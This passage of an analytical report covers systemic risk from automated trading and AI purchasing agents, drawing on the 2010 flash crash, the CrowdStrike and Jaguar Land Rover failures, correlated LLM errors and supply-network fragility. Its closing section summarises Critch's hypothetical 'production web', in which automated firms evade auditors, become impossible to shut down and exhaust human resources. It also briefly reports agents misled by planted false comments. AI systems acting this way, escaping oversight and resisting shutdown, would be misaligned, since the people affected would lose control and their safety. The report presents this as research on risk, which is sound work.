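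*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) made that comparison using records from more than 15,000 accounts. It identified 16 high-frequency traders and a larger group of slower market makers by how they traded in the three days before the crash. Over those three days and the day of the crash, the two groups together never held more than 6,000 contracts net, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000 unless other buyers quickly bought the contracts from them.

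This also explains why the program did so much damage before 2:45 and so little afterwards. It sold about 35,000 contracts during the fall and the other 40,000 while the price was recovering, when there were enough buyers again. Berman pointed out that the program's individual sales did not match every move in the price. In his account, the sale did its harm over several minutes by changing how other traders behaved.

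Kirilenko and colleagues also tested whether the high-frequency traders had behaved differently during the crash. The second-by-second relationship between price changes and these traders' holdings was the same as on the previous three days. An inspector who compared each program with its past behaviour might therefore have found nothing wrong. An earlier draft by Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2010) concluded that the high-frequency traders had not triggered the crash but had made it worse. The two findings are compatible, because selling quickly after a small price drop is harmless on an ordinary day but harmful when buyers are scarce. The official report agrees with this research, but it is not fully independent confirmation, because the regulators partly based their account on the first version of the paper.

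In April 2015, US prosecutors pointed to a third possible cause of the crash. They charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, with spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. His software had placed large sell orders in the E-Mini on the day of the crash, but he switched it off a few minutes before the steepest part of the fall. He pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing in 2016, though the plea did not establish that he had caused the crash. It seems more likely that he helped weaken an already fragile market.

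The 2010 report does not mention Sarao. The data used by Kirilenko and colleagues could not have revealed his spoofing either, because it covered only orders that led to trades, and a spoofer cancels orders before that happens. Similarly, a record of completed deliveries in a supply chain would not show the inflated orders that buyers placed in a shortage and later cancelled.

### Five months to explain twenty minutes

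The regulators published a preliminary report after 12 days. According to Euromoney (2010), it ran to 151 pages and drew on data about 19 billion traded shares, but was "not very illuminating". Berman himself said it contained facts and lines of inquiry but no real explanations.

The CFTC needed only a few weeks to assemble its E-Mini data because the contract trades on a single exchange. The full list of orders showed a fall in demand that traders could not have seen on their screens. The total number of contracts that buyers wanted at any price fell from about 100,000 in the morning to 15,000 by 2:40 and about 1,000 five minutes later. The market still looked healthy to most people because they were watching the number of offers close to the current price, which had stayed stable for most of the day.

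Share trading was harder to reconstruct because shares trade on many exchanges, each with its own data formats and conventions. A dedicated SEC team spent three months getting the data into one database, and even matching a trade with the price quoted at that moment was difficult. Experts warned the team that it was impossible to reconstruct events to the millisecond, so the SEC mostly worked minute by minute. The SEC also couldn't tell from the data alone why firms had stopped trading, so teams of 20 or more staff spent the summer interviewing them, holding up to four interviews a day.

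The final report came out 147 days after the crash, even though the investigators could demand records and had far more data than anyone is likely to have about a supply chain. Much of the delay came from having to combine data from many venues. A supply chain of separate companies would be more like the stock market, whose data is spread out in this way, than the E-Mini market, which runs on one exchange.

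### Halts, price bands and limits

Regulators responded with several measures that work at different points in the market.

| Measure | What it measures | Who acts | Time to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause for a single share | A move of 10% within five minutes | The exchanges, automatically | About five weeks |
| Price band for a single share | Distance from the average price of the last five minutes | The exchanges, automatically | Almost three years (April 2013) |
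| Market-wide circuit breaker | Fall in the S&P 500 since the previous day's close | All exchanges, automatically | In place since 1988; new limits from April 2013 |
| Pre-trade limits | Each order's size, price and effect on the customer's credit | The broker, before the order reaches an exchange | Proposed before the crash; in force in 2011 |
| Consolidated Audit Trail | Orders, changes, cancellations and trades in shares and options | Nobody during trading; regulators investigate afterwards | Brokers began reporting in 2020, and the last stage came in 2024 |

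The pause for single shares was quick to build because each exchange already had its own price data. But one mistaken trade at an absurd price could halt a share that was otherwise trading normally. Price bands avoid this by blocking trades too far from the recent average price, typically more than 5% or 10% above or below it. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, the exchange that lists the share halts trading for five minutes, and the other exchanges must follow. This removed one source of the confusion in 2010, when firms had paused separately.

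Market-wide circuit breakers now stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7%, and again if it falls by 13%. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. On 6 May 2010, the S&P 500 fell by as much as 8.58% and the Dow Jones index by as much as 9.16% (SEC and CFTC, 2010). The rule at the time used the Dow and started at 10%, so it was not triggered. The current rule would have stopped trading, but it is unclear whether that would have helped, since most shares recovered within 15 minutes anyway. The breakers tripped four times in March 2020, during a much longer fall at the start of the pandemic.

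Pre-trade limits are similar to the guardrails on a company's purchasing agent. A broker has to block orders that exceed a customer's credit limit or look like mistakes. Such limits can catch a typing error that adds three zeros to an order, but they would probably not have stopped the fund's sale, because it was deliberate and the fund could afford it. The harm depended on how many buyers were left, which was not a factor in an individual broker's limits.

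### The halts of 24 August 2015

The new rules faced their first severe test on 24 August 2015, after a sharp fall in markets abroad. According to the SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015), the E-Mini fell 5%, the maximum allowed, before the stock market opened. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* gives the SEC's count of 1,278 trading halts that day. Of these, 1,058 affected 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds that hold a basket of shares and trade like a share.

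These funds are vulnerable because their value depends on the shares they hold. Market makers normally use current share prices to work out what a fund is worth, and they reduce their risk by trading those shares. BlackRock (2015) found that almost half the shares listed on the New York Stock Exchange had not opened by 9:40 that morning, and trading in others kept halting. Market makers then had to guess the funds' value and could not protect themselves against a wrong guess. Many therefore offered to trade less, so prices moved further and set off more halts.

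*Strengthening U.S. equity market structure to better address extreme volatility* (Wilson, Pearson and colleagues, 2016), a study for the New York Stock Exchange, reports that the number of shares on offer at the best prices fell by around 80% in two of the most heavily traded funds. Many market makers told the exchange that they had wanted to buy more but safeguards prevented them. They cited their own pre-trade limits, trading halts, the possibility that trades might be cancelled and the fear that a market-wide circuit breaker was about to trip. Each safeguard had a purpose, but together they kept out some of the buyers who could have stopped the fall.

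*Key Findings On SEC's Aug. 24 Data Dump* (Nadig, 2015) reports that 60% of the halts came while prices were rising from their lows. One reason was that the bands were twice as wide just after the opening, so prices could fall in larger steps than they could later climb. Suppose a $50 fund falls by two steps of 20%, to $40 and then $32. If the bands then narrow to 10% and each restart begins at the last limit, the fund reaches new limits at $35.20, $38.72, $42.59 and $46.85 before it can return to $50. With a five-minute halt at each limit, the recovery includes 20 minutes without trading.

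The halts did protect some investors from selling at even worse prices, and 80% of exchange-traded products never halted. Wilson and colleagues recommended keeping the bands but making restarts smoother, for example by extending a halt until buyers and sellers were closer to balance and by having every exchange follow the same procedure. They also suggested studying a market-wide breaker based on the number of halted securities. Unlike the breakers for single shares, it would measure whether the safeguards themselves were overwhelming the market.

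### The Consolidated Audit Trail

An audit trail is a record that lets someone reconstruct the order and origin of events. Three weeks after the crash, the SEC proposed one for all US share trading. Berman said he could have explained the crash months earlier if such a trail had existed. The SEC adopted the rule in 2012 and approved a detailed plan in 2016. Brokers began reporting in June 2020, ten years after the crash.

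The audit trail follows an order from the customer's broker through every exchange it reaches, including any changes or cancellation. Brokers must keep their clocks within 50 milliseconds of official time so that the sequence is reliable. They report by the next morning, so the audit trail cannot stop a crash in progress. It also does not cover futures, so investigators of another flash crash would still have to combine it with separate records from the futures market where the 2010 crash began.

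The audit trail's cost had reached about $250 million a year by 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Market Surveillance Tool in Jeopardy After Citadel Win* (2025). The exchanges run it, but a 2023 funding order let them pass their entire share of the cost to brokers. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, and the American Securities Association challenged the order, and a federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025. National Law Review's *A CAT-astrophic Funding Model?* (2025) explains that the court objected to the exchanges keeping control while others paid, and to the SEC's reliance on an outdated economic analysis. The ruling left the audit trail in place.

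The SEC has since approved a two-year arrangement that splits the cost of each trade equally among the exchange, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*. In February 2026, it declined to immediately stop the system's operators from spending money they had collected under the old plan, Corso (2026) reported in *SEC Rejects Call To Halt Consolidated Audit Trail Spending*. By May, Citadel and the association had brought a new challenge in the same court. SIFMA, the securities industry's main trade body, supports them in its *Motion for Leave to File Brief of Amicus Curiae* (2026).

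Others object to the data collection itself. The New Civil Liberties Alliance's *In NCLA Amicus Win, Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC Order* (2025) argues that the audit trail is illegal because Congress never authorised it, and a separate lawsuit in Texas challenges it on constitutional grounds. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner acknowledges that the SEC has reduced the personal information the system collects and allowed it to delete some older records, but argues that such changes can't fix a constitutional defect. Deloitte's *SEC Requests Feedback on Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the SEC asked for public comments on nearly every aspect of the audit trail, including its purpose, cost, design and privacy. The audit trail's funding and scope were still unsettled then, sixteen years after the crash.

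### Stopping a market and stopping deliveries

Supply chains lack most of what made these measures possible. Every E-Mini contract is identical, and every order goes through a single exchange with its own clock and a regulator that can demand its records. In a supply chain, a case of coffee may hold 12 packs at one company and 24 at another. Companies place orders under private contracts, and no authority can see all of the orders. If a wholesaler limits orders during a shortage, a shop's agent can try another that has no limit.

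A supply-chain audit trail would probably face the same disputes over cost and privacy, and it would also reveal the companies' suppliers and prices to competitors. A cheaper option is for each company to keep its own records in a common format, with accurate times and cancelled orders included, and hand them over only after a serious failure. The SEC lost three months in large part because records were in different formats, so agreeing on one format in advance could save a lot of time even without a central database.

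Supply chains have an advantage over stock markets because cancelling a harmful order before the truck leaves is much cleaner than cancelling a trade after the shares have been resold. That advantage shrinks if agents commit their companies to new contracts within seconds.

The largest difference is the harm a halt can do. Investors who can't sell shares for five minutes may lose money, but the shares don't spoil, and few people need to sell immediately. But a pharmacy keeps dispensing medicine while deliveries are stopped. If it has 60 packs and dispenses 20 a day, it runs out in three days. If new orders take two days to arrive and none are on the way, its ordering agent can pause for at most one day.

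A halt can also cause the shortage it was meant to prevent. Suppose the agents of all 20 shops stop ordering coffee for three days, and the wholesaler's limit of 1,000 cases a week is the most its trucks can carry. The shops usually order 800 cases a week in total, so they miss about 343. If they try to replace these the following week on top of their normal orders, they need 1,143 cases, more than the trucks can deliver.

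A supply chain therefore needs a safe reduced mode instead of an off switch. In this mode, agents would keep ordering from their existing suppliers at the last agreed prices, in quantities based on average sales before the trouble began. They would stop negotiating, changing suppliers and building up extra stock. The 20 shops would together order their usual 800 cases, instead of 1,200 or none.

The wholesaler is well placed to trigger the reduced mode because it sees all 20 shops' orders. But it benefits from selling more coffee, and in a real shortage it might prefer to let the shops bid against each other. The companies would have to agree on the trigger beforehand, perhaps a 25% rise in total orders without a matching rise in sales at the tills. They could also share the number of agents in reduced mode, much as the proposed market-wide breaker would use the number of halted securities.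 This would help them spot trouble across the chain without revealing anyone's prices or stock.

If an epidemic doubles demand for a medicine during reduced mode, ordering last month's average would leave patients without it, so a person must be able to approve larger orders quickly. The return to normal also needs planning, since restarts caused much of the trouble in August 2015. Letting five shops leave reduced mode each day would be safer than releasing all 20 at once. Basic orders must also continue when the ordinary software is down, so they can't depend on the same computers and suppliers as the system they replace.

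## The CrowdStrike and Jaguar Land Rover failures, and registers of shared dependence

A company can break that rule without knowing it. A grocer that buys from two wholesalers seems to have a backup, but if both wholesalers use the same security software, one fault can stop them both. Two recent failures, at the security company CrowdStrike in July 2024 and the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover in autumn 2025, show how companies with no obvious connection can be disrupted by the same failure. AI agents caused neither, but they are also software that many companies buy from a few suppliers, so a faulty agent could spread trouble in similar ways.

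A shared cause makes joint failures far more likely, as with the ten buyers whose agents all ran on one model. Two wholesalers that are each down on 1% of days fail together on one day in 10,000 if their problems are unrelated, but on about one day in 200 if half of those days come from a program they both use. The shared cause is hard to detect because the grocer can't see it in either wholesaler's record alone.

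### A missing value in a CrowdStrike update

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, which watches companies' computers for signs of attack. Part of it runs in the core of the operating system and loads while the computer is starting. In 2024, CrowdStrike updated Falcon in two ways. It released new versions of the program in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It also sent small files of detection rules, which it wanted to deliver quickly because attackers keep changing their methods. Customers could not delay these files.

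According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released a faulty rule file at 04:09 UTC on 19 July and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. Windows computers that received the file in that time crashed. Customers that had stayed on an older version of Falcon as a precaution were still at risk if that version was released at the end of February or later.

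CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a type of rule that had 21 fields, while the program that applied the rules supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Nobody noticed for months because every earlier rule had a wildcard in the last field. A wildcard accepts anything, so the program never needed the missing value. Then a new rule required a specific value in that field. The program tried to read the missing value from memory beyond the end of its list, which crashed Windows.

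Several checks could have caught this. The automated tests used 12 cases, all with the wildcard in the last field. Another program checked the new rules before release, but it assumed that all 21 values would be there. CrowdStrike trusted the new rules partly because four earlier rules of the same type had worked on customers' machines.

The update crashed more than 8.5 million Windows machines, according to Vumetric's *CrowdStrike engages external experts, details causes of massive outage* (2024). Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it, but a computer that crashes every time it starts can't reliably download a correction. Technicians often had to start machines in a recovery mode and delete the file by hand. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that more than 97% of the usual number of machines were online by 24 July and about 99% by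 29 July, ten days after the update.

CrowdStrike now sends rule files out in stages and lets customers decide when and where to install them. If the first stage had covered 1% of the affected machines, and the company had noticed the crashes before going further, about 85,000 computers would have failed instead of 8.5 million.

Companies that supply purchasing agents could release their updates in the same way. However, a faulty agent may be harder to spot than a faulty security program that crashes millions of computers. An agent that starts ordering 10% too much after an update keeps working, and its owner may take weeks to connect the extra stock with the update.

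### Five weeks without Jaguar Land Rover's orders

Jaguar Land Rover's suppliers depended on a shared customer, unlike CrowdStrike's customers, who depended on a shared supplier. After a cyberattack, the carmaker shut down its systems worldwide. Production stopped for five weeks from 1 September 2025, according to MCAC's *Jaguar Land Rover hack is costliest cyber attack in UK history* (2025), a news report on a Maryland state website. The data services company HaystackID says production began to return gradually on 8 October.

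Suppliers had little information to plan with during the pause. On 23 September, Jaguar Land Rover extended it to 1 October, to give clarity "for the coming week" (*Statement on Cyber Incident*, 2025). Two days later, the company said it had increased its capacity to process invoices and was working through a backlog of payments to suppliers. Some suppliers were therefore short of new orders and still waiting to be paid for past work.

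The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that classifies cyberattacks by cost and reach, estimated that the Jaguar Land Rover attack cost the UK economy £1.9 billion (range £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion). It also estimated that the attack affected more than 5,000 UK organisations, according to the security news site teiss. ITPro's *Former NCSC head says the Jaguar Land Rover attack* adds that the estimate excludes any ransom and could rise if the attack had seriously damaged factory systems. The Independent's *Jaguar Land Rover cyber attack the costliest in UK history* (2025) reports that suppliers warned many of them could collapse without aid or a quick restart. The government agreed to guarantee most of a loan to the carmaker.

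The figures of £1.9 billion and 5,000 organisations both come from a model. An estimate like this can give a good idea of the scale of the damage, but it doesn't identify the companies in trouble. Jaguar Land Rover's own invoices would show its direct suppliers, but not their suppliers or how long each company could last without orders.

This makes it hard to direct help to the lower tiers. A carmaker may never have heard of the small firm that makes springs for its seat supplier, and a loan to the carmaker reaches that firm only if the carmaker pays the seat supplier and the seat supplier then orders more springs. If the spring maker closes in the fourth week of the shutdown, the seat supplier may be unable to deliver when the car factory reopens in the sixth.

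### When a small shock causes a large collapse

*Supply Network Formation and Fragility* (Elliott, Golub and Leduc, 2022) models how far such failures can spread. In the model, a firm can produce only if it has at least one working supplier for each of its inputs. Every link between a buyer and a supplier works with the same probability, called the relationship strength. A link might fail because a delivery is late or the supplier has misunderstood what the buyer needs.

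Suppose a coffee roaster needs beans and packaging and has two possible suppliers of each. Every link has a strength of 0.90, and all four suppliers are working. Both bean links fail at once 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1), so the roaster gets beans 99% of the time. It gets both beans and packaging about 98% of the time.

The suppliers need suppliers of their own, however, and may have nothing to sell. Let r be the share of suppliers that are working, x the strength of each link, n the number of suppliers for each input and m the number of inputs. The share of buyers that can produce is then:

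(1 − (1 − x × r)ⁿ)ᵐ

The result becomes r for the next tier. The table starts from raw materials that are always available and applies the formula repeatedly, with two inputs and two suppliers for each input.

| Strength of each link | Firms working after 1 tier | After 5 tiers | After 10 tiers | After 15 tiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 98% | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| 0.85 | 96% | 90% | 87% | 87% |
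| 0.80 | 92% | 74% | 42% | Less than 0.1% |

Weakening the links from 0.90 to 0.85 does moderate damage, but weakening them further to 0.80 destroys a long enough chain. The threshold is 27/32, or about 0.844. Above it, losses shrink from tier to tier and production settles at 79% or more, while below it losses keep accumulating. This sudden collapse occurs only when firms need several inputs that can fail. If each firm needed just one, production would decline smoothly as the links weakened.

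Companies can make their links stronger, for example by finding more partners or writing better contracts, but this costs money. Each company spends only as much as benefits its own business, without counting the losses that its failure would cause its customers and their customers. Near the threshold, it also gains less from its own spending when other companies spend more. Elliott and colleagues show that, under a range of conditions, these separate decisions leave some supply networks right at the threshold. A planner who counted everyone's losses would never stop there, because a little more spending would save a great deal of production.

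A network on the edge of collapse can look healthy because it copes well with a fire at one factory, when most buyers have another supplier. But it is vulnerable to anything that weakens all the links slightly at once, such as tighter credit or the transport delays of the pandemic. A faulty update to a widely used purchasing agent could have the same effect. If it spoiled one order in 17, it would reduce the strength of every link from 0.85 to 0.80.

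The collapse is complete only in very deep networks. After five tiers, the same update would reduce the share of working firms from 90% to 74%, a serious but partial loss. The basic model also leaves out spare stock and time for buyers to look for new suppliers, both of which would reduce the losses. It doesn't show how close any real supply chain is to its threshold, and a company that measured its own links at 0.85 couldn't tell how close its chain was either.

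Agents might make the network safer by finding more suppliers. With three suppliers for each input instead of two, the threshold falls from 0.844 to about 0.65. But the extra suppliers help only if the links fail independently. If all three suppliers use agents that misread the same order in the same way, the buyer gains very little from having a third.

### Different models, the same mistakes

Companies could try to avoid shared errors by using agents built on different models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 349 models on another. When both models in a pair got a question in the first set wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. For the second set, the figures were 42% and 13%.

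When two models both got a question wrong, they were more likely to give the same answer if they shared a developer or basic design. The same was true of more accurate models, even when their developers and designs differed. Buying a better model may therefore reduce the number of mistakes but make the remaining ones more likely to match those of other models. Some pairs gave almost identical wrong answers. A Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

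The researchers also simulated hiring, which resembles choosing suppliers. Each of 20 employers used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3% (0.75²⁰) expected if the rankings had been unrelated. Some of this difference is expected, since good judges would agree about a weak applicant. But if one buyer's agent wrongly rejects a small supplier, the other buyers' agents may reject it too.

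Later studies disagree about how much it helps to combine models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a legal question incorrectly chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but the vote often did not select it.

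Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, found more benefit from combining versions of a program. They had AI coding agents write 48 versions of the same missile-defence program and ran each on a million test cases. Two or more versions failed together on 429 cases, compared with the 115 expected if the versions failed independently. Yet letting three versions vote reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and more than two-thirds of the possible trios never failed.

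These results are consistent because Ron and colleagues compared the vote with an average version, while the Colombian study compared it with the best model. A vote can easily beat an average version and still lose to the best model. Much of the overlap in the programs also came from unclear parts of the specification, and programs written by people had failed together in a similar experiment in 1986. Companies that give their agents the same ambiguous purchasing contract could have this problem whichever models they use.

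Forecasting matters more directly for ordering. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to estimate the probability of 568 events. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. This figure probably exaggerates how similar the models are, because Spiro calculated each error by subtracting the outcome, 0 or 1, from the forecast, and the outcomes were the same for every model. Two forecasters who gave every event a 50% chance would therefore have perfectly correlated errors.

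Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, avoided much of this problem by looking at decisions. They gave seven models the same 64 trading situations and measured how much each model bought or sold. After removing the part of each decision that the gap between the price and the asset's true value could explain, they found that what remained was similar across models, and more so for more capable models. Sharing a developer made no significant difference, unlike in the study by Kim and colleagues.

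A formula shows what such similarity does to a group. If N models have an average correlation of ρ, their average decision is as steady as that of this many independent models:

N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

The figures in the trading study imply a correlation of about 0.48. At that correlation, ten models are equivalent to about 1.9 independent ones, and a thousand are equivalent to only 2.1. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites a similar finding from a prediction market, where ten forecasting models were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones.

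Agreement between agents can also be useful. When Ross and colleagues let their models trade in a simulated market, prices stayed closer to the asset's true value as models replaced traders who bought and sold at random. The researchers then added false comments claiming that the asset was worth 25% to 30% less than it appeared. With only AI traders in the market, prices were then five to seven times further from the true value than with only random traders. The comments included an instruction to use the lower value, so the test partly measured how easily someone could mislead the agents. Agents that read the same report of a port strike could likewise all prepare well if the report is true, or all hoard coffee if it is false.

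### Europe's register of technology suppliers

No single company can see these shared weaknesses in its own records. European financial regulators have tried to make some of them visible. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU law adopted in 2022, requires financial companies to keep comprehensive inventories of their technology contracts (PwC Legal, 2026). The law applies to banks, insurers, investment firms and crypto-asset companies, according to RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?*, and the contracts cover cloud computing, software, data analysis and networks.

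One bank's inventory shows only which providers that bank uses. The EU's three financial supervisory authorities combined the inventories to see which providers many companies relied on. They then assessed how critical each provider was. According to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*, they considered the provider's importance to the financial system, how easily customers could replace it, how concentrated the dependence was and how many services it provided.

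On 18 November 2025, the European Supervisory Authorities named the first 19 critical providers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle and SAP, along with data centres and specialist financial technology firms. The European Banking Authority is the lead overseer for all 19, according to the authorities' *Joint Committee Annual Report 2025* (2026).

Under DORA, the lead overseer can demand information from a critical provider, inspect it and recommend changes. It can also fine a provider that refuses to cooperate with an investigation, but it cannot order a provider to follow its recommendations. As a last resort, national regulators can tell banks to stop using the service. That threat is weakest against providers that are hard to replace, and the authorities choose providers for oversight partly on that basis.

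The authorities planned their first year of oversight for 2026 and began charging the providers for it. In June they published their first annual overview of major technology incidents. Financial companies had reported 3,383 incidents, about one for every five or six companies, according to EIOPA (2026), the EU's insurance and pensions authority. Around a third affected more than one country, and only 10% involved cybersecurity. The direct effect on customers and transactions was generally limited. According to PayTechLaw's *Digital Resilience in Reality*, failures involving outside companies caused almost a third of the incidents.

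These figures suggest that DORA addresses a real problem. They do not show whether it helps, because the incidents took place in 2025 and the authorities named the critical providers only in November of that year. There is also no earlier overview to compare the figures with.

### A register for supply-chain agents

Companies whose agents trade with each other could keep a similar register, but it would need to list the model underlying each agent as well as the vendor. In the coffee example, the grocer, two wholesalers, factory and carrier might buy their agents from five different vendors, four of which use the same model. The companies would seem to have five independent suppliers, but a change to that model could affect four of the companies on the same day.

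| What a company would record | What the combined register could reveal |
|---|---|
| The decisions each agent makes and the money involved | Where a failure would do the most damage |
| The vendor, underlying model and version | Which companies' agents could fail together |
| Who can update the agent, and whether updates come in stages | Where one faulty update could reach everyone at once |
| The cloud provider and sources of data | Shared dependence behind agents that look different |
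| Any customer that provides a large share of sales | Suppliers at risk if that customer stops buying |
| The backup ordering method and what it relies on | Backups that would fail with the main system |

If such a register showed that 12 of 20 shops relied on the same model, the vendors could update three shops at a time and compare the updated shops' orders with those of the others for a few days. A bank or government that wanted to help after a shutdown could also use the register to find the spring maker much sooner.

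Such a register would still miss dependence that doesn't appear in a contract. Two agents can use models from different developers and make the same mistakes, and a false news story can reach both without either company paying for it. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, suggest a way to find some of these similarities. They compared the written answers of 38 models by measuring how much of one model's text a compression program could reuse when compressing another's. After accounting for chance, the most different pairs made the same mistakes about half as often as the most similar pairs. Comparing the meaning of the answers did not reveal this pattern. The overall link between text similarity and shared mistakes was modest, though, and the researchers tested models on their own, without the data and tools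 that a purchasing agent has.

A simpler check would be to give every agent the same hundred difficult situations, such as a missing delivery or an absurd price, and record which ones make the same bad decision. But CrowdStrike's 12 test cases missed the fault because they all had the same setting in the field that mattered. This check could fail in the same way if, for example, the supplier's stock figures were correct in every situation.

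The register would also describe companies one at a time. It would not show how their agents respond to each other, which is where Perrow's interactive complexity arises, or how close the supply chain is to the threshold in the model by Elliott and colleagues. Each company could help others estimate how close the threshold is by reporting how often its deliveries fail, but suppliers might be reluctant to publish figures that make them look unreliable.

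Keeping the register current would also be difficult. The European authorities took from April to November 2025 to choose the critical providers, while a model developer can change its product overnight. Companies would probably need their vendors to report each new version automatically.

The hardest problem may be deciding who runs the register. As with a supply-chain audit trail, no common regulator could demand the records, and competitors would learn who each company's partners are. A full list would also show attackers which company to hit to cause the most damage. The companies could agree to report only their software, not their suppliers and customers. That would be enough to warn them about another failure like CrowdStrike's, but the register would not show their dependence on the spring maker.

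## The "production web" scenario of catastrophic loss of control

People were able to step in after each of the failures described so far. Exchanges cancelled trades, technicians deleted a faulty file, and Jaguar Land Rover restarted its factories. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher and former algorithmic stock trader, has described a future in which people can no longer intervene. His March 2021 online essay, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, tells several versions of a story in which automated companies learn to supply each other with everything they need, and humanity dies out although nobody intended it. He calls this network of companies the "production web". "Multipolar" means that power is spread among many organisations or AI systems.

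The essay uses the story to argue that a certain kind of risk deserves more research, not to predict that these events will happen. The story's value therefore depends on whether each step could plausibly follow from the one before.

### How the companies stop needing people

The story begins with software that analyses a company's cash flow, workflows and messages, and recommends more profitable decisions to managers. Managers find they can automate most of their own jobs by letting the software direct their staff, and companies that don't use it fall behind.

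The most automated companies negotiate and complete deals fastest, and over time they form a small economy of their own. In the 2021 version, they work in materials, property, construction and utilities, alongside manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Critch and Russell (2023) retell the story in *TASRA* and add freight and logistics. Together, these companies can extract materials, build factories, power them and move the goods without buying anything from outside the group. Within a few years, most of their workers have left with generous retirement packages.

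In the coffee example, every step would look like good business. The grocer's agent would buy from the wholesaler that answers within seconds, so a wholesaler whose staff had to approve each deal would lose the sale.

At first, people benefit from plentiful, cheap goods. This makes it hard to prove in court that the companies are doing harm, because harm under competition law depends mainly on whether consumers are worse off. The companies find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, so auditors can no longer trace their transactions. Even board members can't tell whether their companies serve people or merely keep them content. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the companies for basic needs and can no longer shut down their well-defended facilities. The companies keep using up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines don't need, until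 people can't survive.

Critch and Russell also consider less final outcomes. People might shut the web down, but doing so would cause decades of economic disruption and possibly famine. Critch and Russell compare people's dependence on the web to that of ants that feed on acacia trees, lose the ability to digest anything else and end up protecting the trees.

In a much faster version, automated organisations that trade in a new digital currency multiply from five to dozens within a month. By the end of the first year they are building 100,000 free houses a day, and they give homeowners cars and yachts to discourage them from supporting regulation. They then build factories that each produce five more factories a day. At that rate, one factory would become more than 60 million in ten days (6¹⁰), so this version depends heavily on materials and energy being available almost everywhere.

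### Robust agent-agnostic processes

Critch calls the pattern behind these stories a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning that it tends to continue no matter which person, company or AI system carries out each part. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up (robustness). Different people can lead at different times, and the group still arrives at the same place (agent-agnosticism).

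He changes the details of the production web to show the same pattern, and each version ends the same way. In one version, AI replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate themselves to keep up, and regulators demand detailed reports on how the companies spend their money. But countries with looser rules attract more of the companies and grow faster, so stricter countries relax their rules too.

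Critch argues that competition works as a control loop. Just as a thermostat returns a room to the same temperature whatever disturbed it, competition replaces slow producers with faster ones, whoever they are. If one wholesaler saw the danger and put its human buyers back in charge, its customers would move to a faster rival, and the chain would soon be as automated as before.

Correcting or shutting down individual agents would therefore not be enough. Critch also wants to reduce the competitive pressure and find more cooperative ways for companies to deal with each other. He thinks changing the whole group's direction can be easier than changing one member's, just as it may be easier to talk everyone out of the restaurant than to persuade one friend to leave the group.

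The idea is useful, but the stories are weak evidence for it. Critch wrote all the versions, so their common ending doesn't show that real events would end the same way. He also acknowledges that some such processes are beneficial and that companies in some industries have competed to be safer, so we have to examine each industry to learn whether competition removes people or protects them.

### Risks for which no one is accountable

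*TASRA* includes the production web in its classification of ways AI could harm a whole society. The classification has six types, based on who created the technology and what they expected. The supply-chain examples in the table are illustrations.

| Type of risk | Who creates the AI, and what they expect | Supply-chain example |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion of responsibility | Many creators, none of them mainly accountable | The production web |
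| Bigger than expected | One group that expects no major effect | A small ordering tool that a whole industry adopts |
| Worse than expected | One group that expects a large benefit | An agent that protects its users from shortages by moving them to everyone else |
| Willful indifference | One group that foresees harm as a side effect | A vendor that knows its agents encourage hoarding and keeps selling them |
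| Criminal weaponization | A non-state group that intends harm | A gang that uses agents to disrupt deliveries |
| State weaponization | A state that intends harm | A government that uses agents to cut off another country's supplies |

For the last five types, a court or regulator can at least look for a responsible group, but with diffuse responsibility, each company may have behaved acceptably. Critch and Russell give the 2010 flash crash as a real example and argue that such risks call for new rules of behaviour for all participants.

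They take food regulation as their model. Small amounts of lead in food can gradually damage people's mental health, although nobody could notice the lead in a single meal. The US Food and Drug Administration therefore requires testing, and grocery stores and pharmacies have to keep legible records. The comparison works well for harm that builds up slowly across many companies, but regulators don't yet know what to measure in a chain of trading agents, while lead is a known poison with a standard test.

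### Christiano's objection

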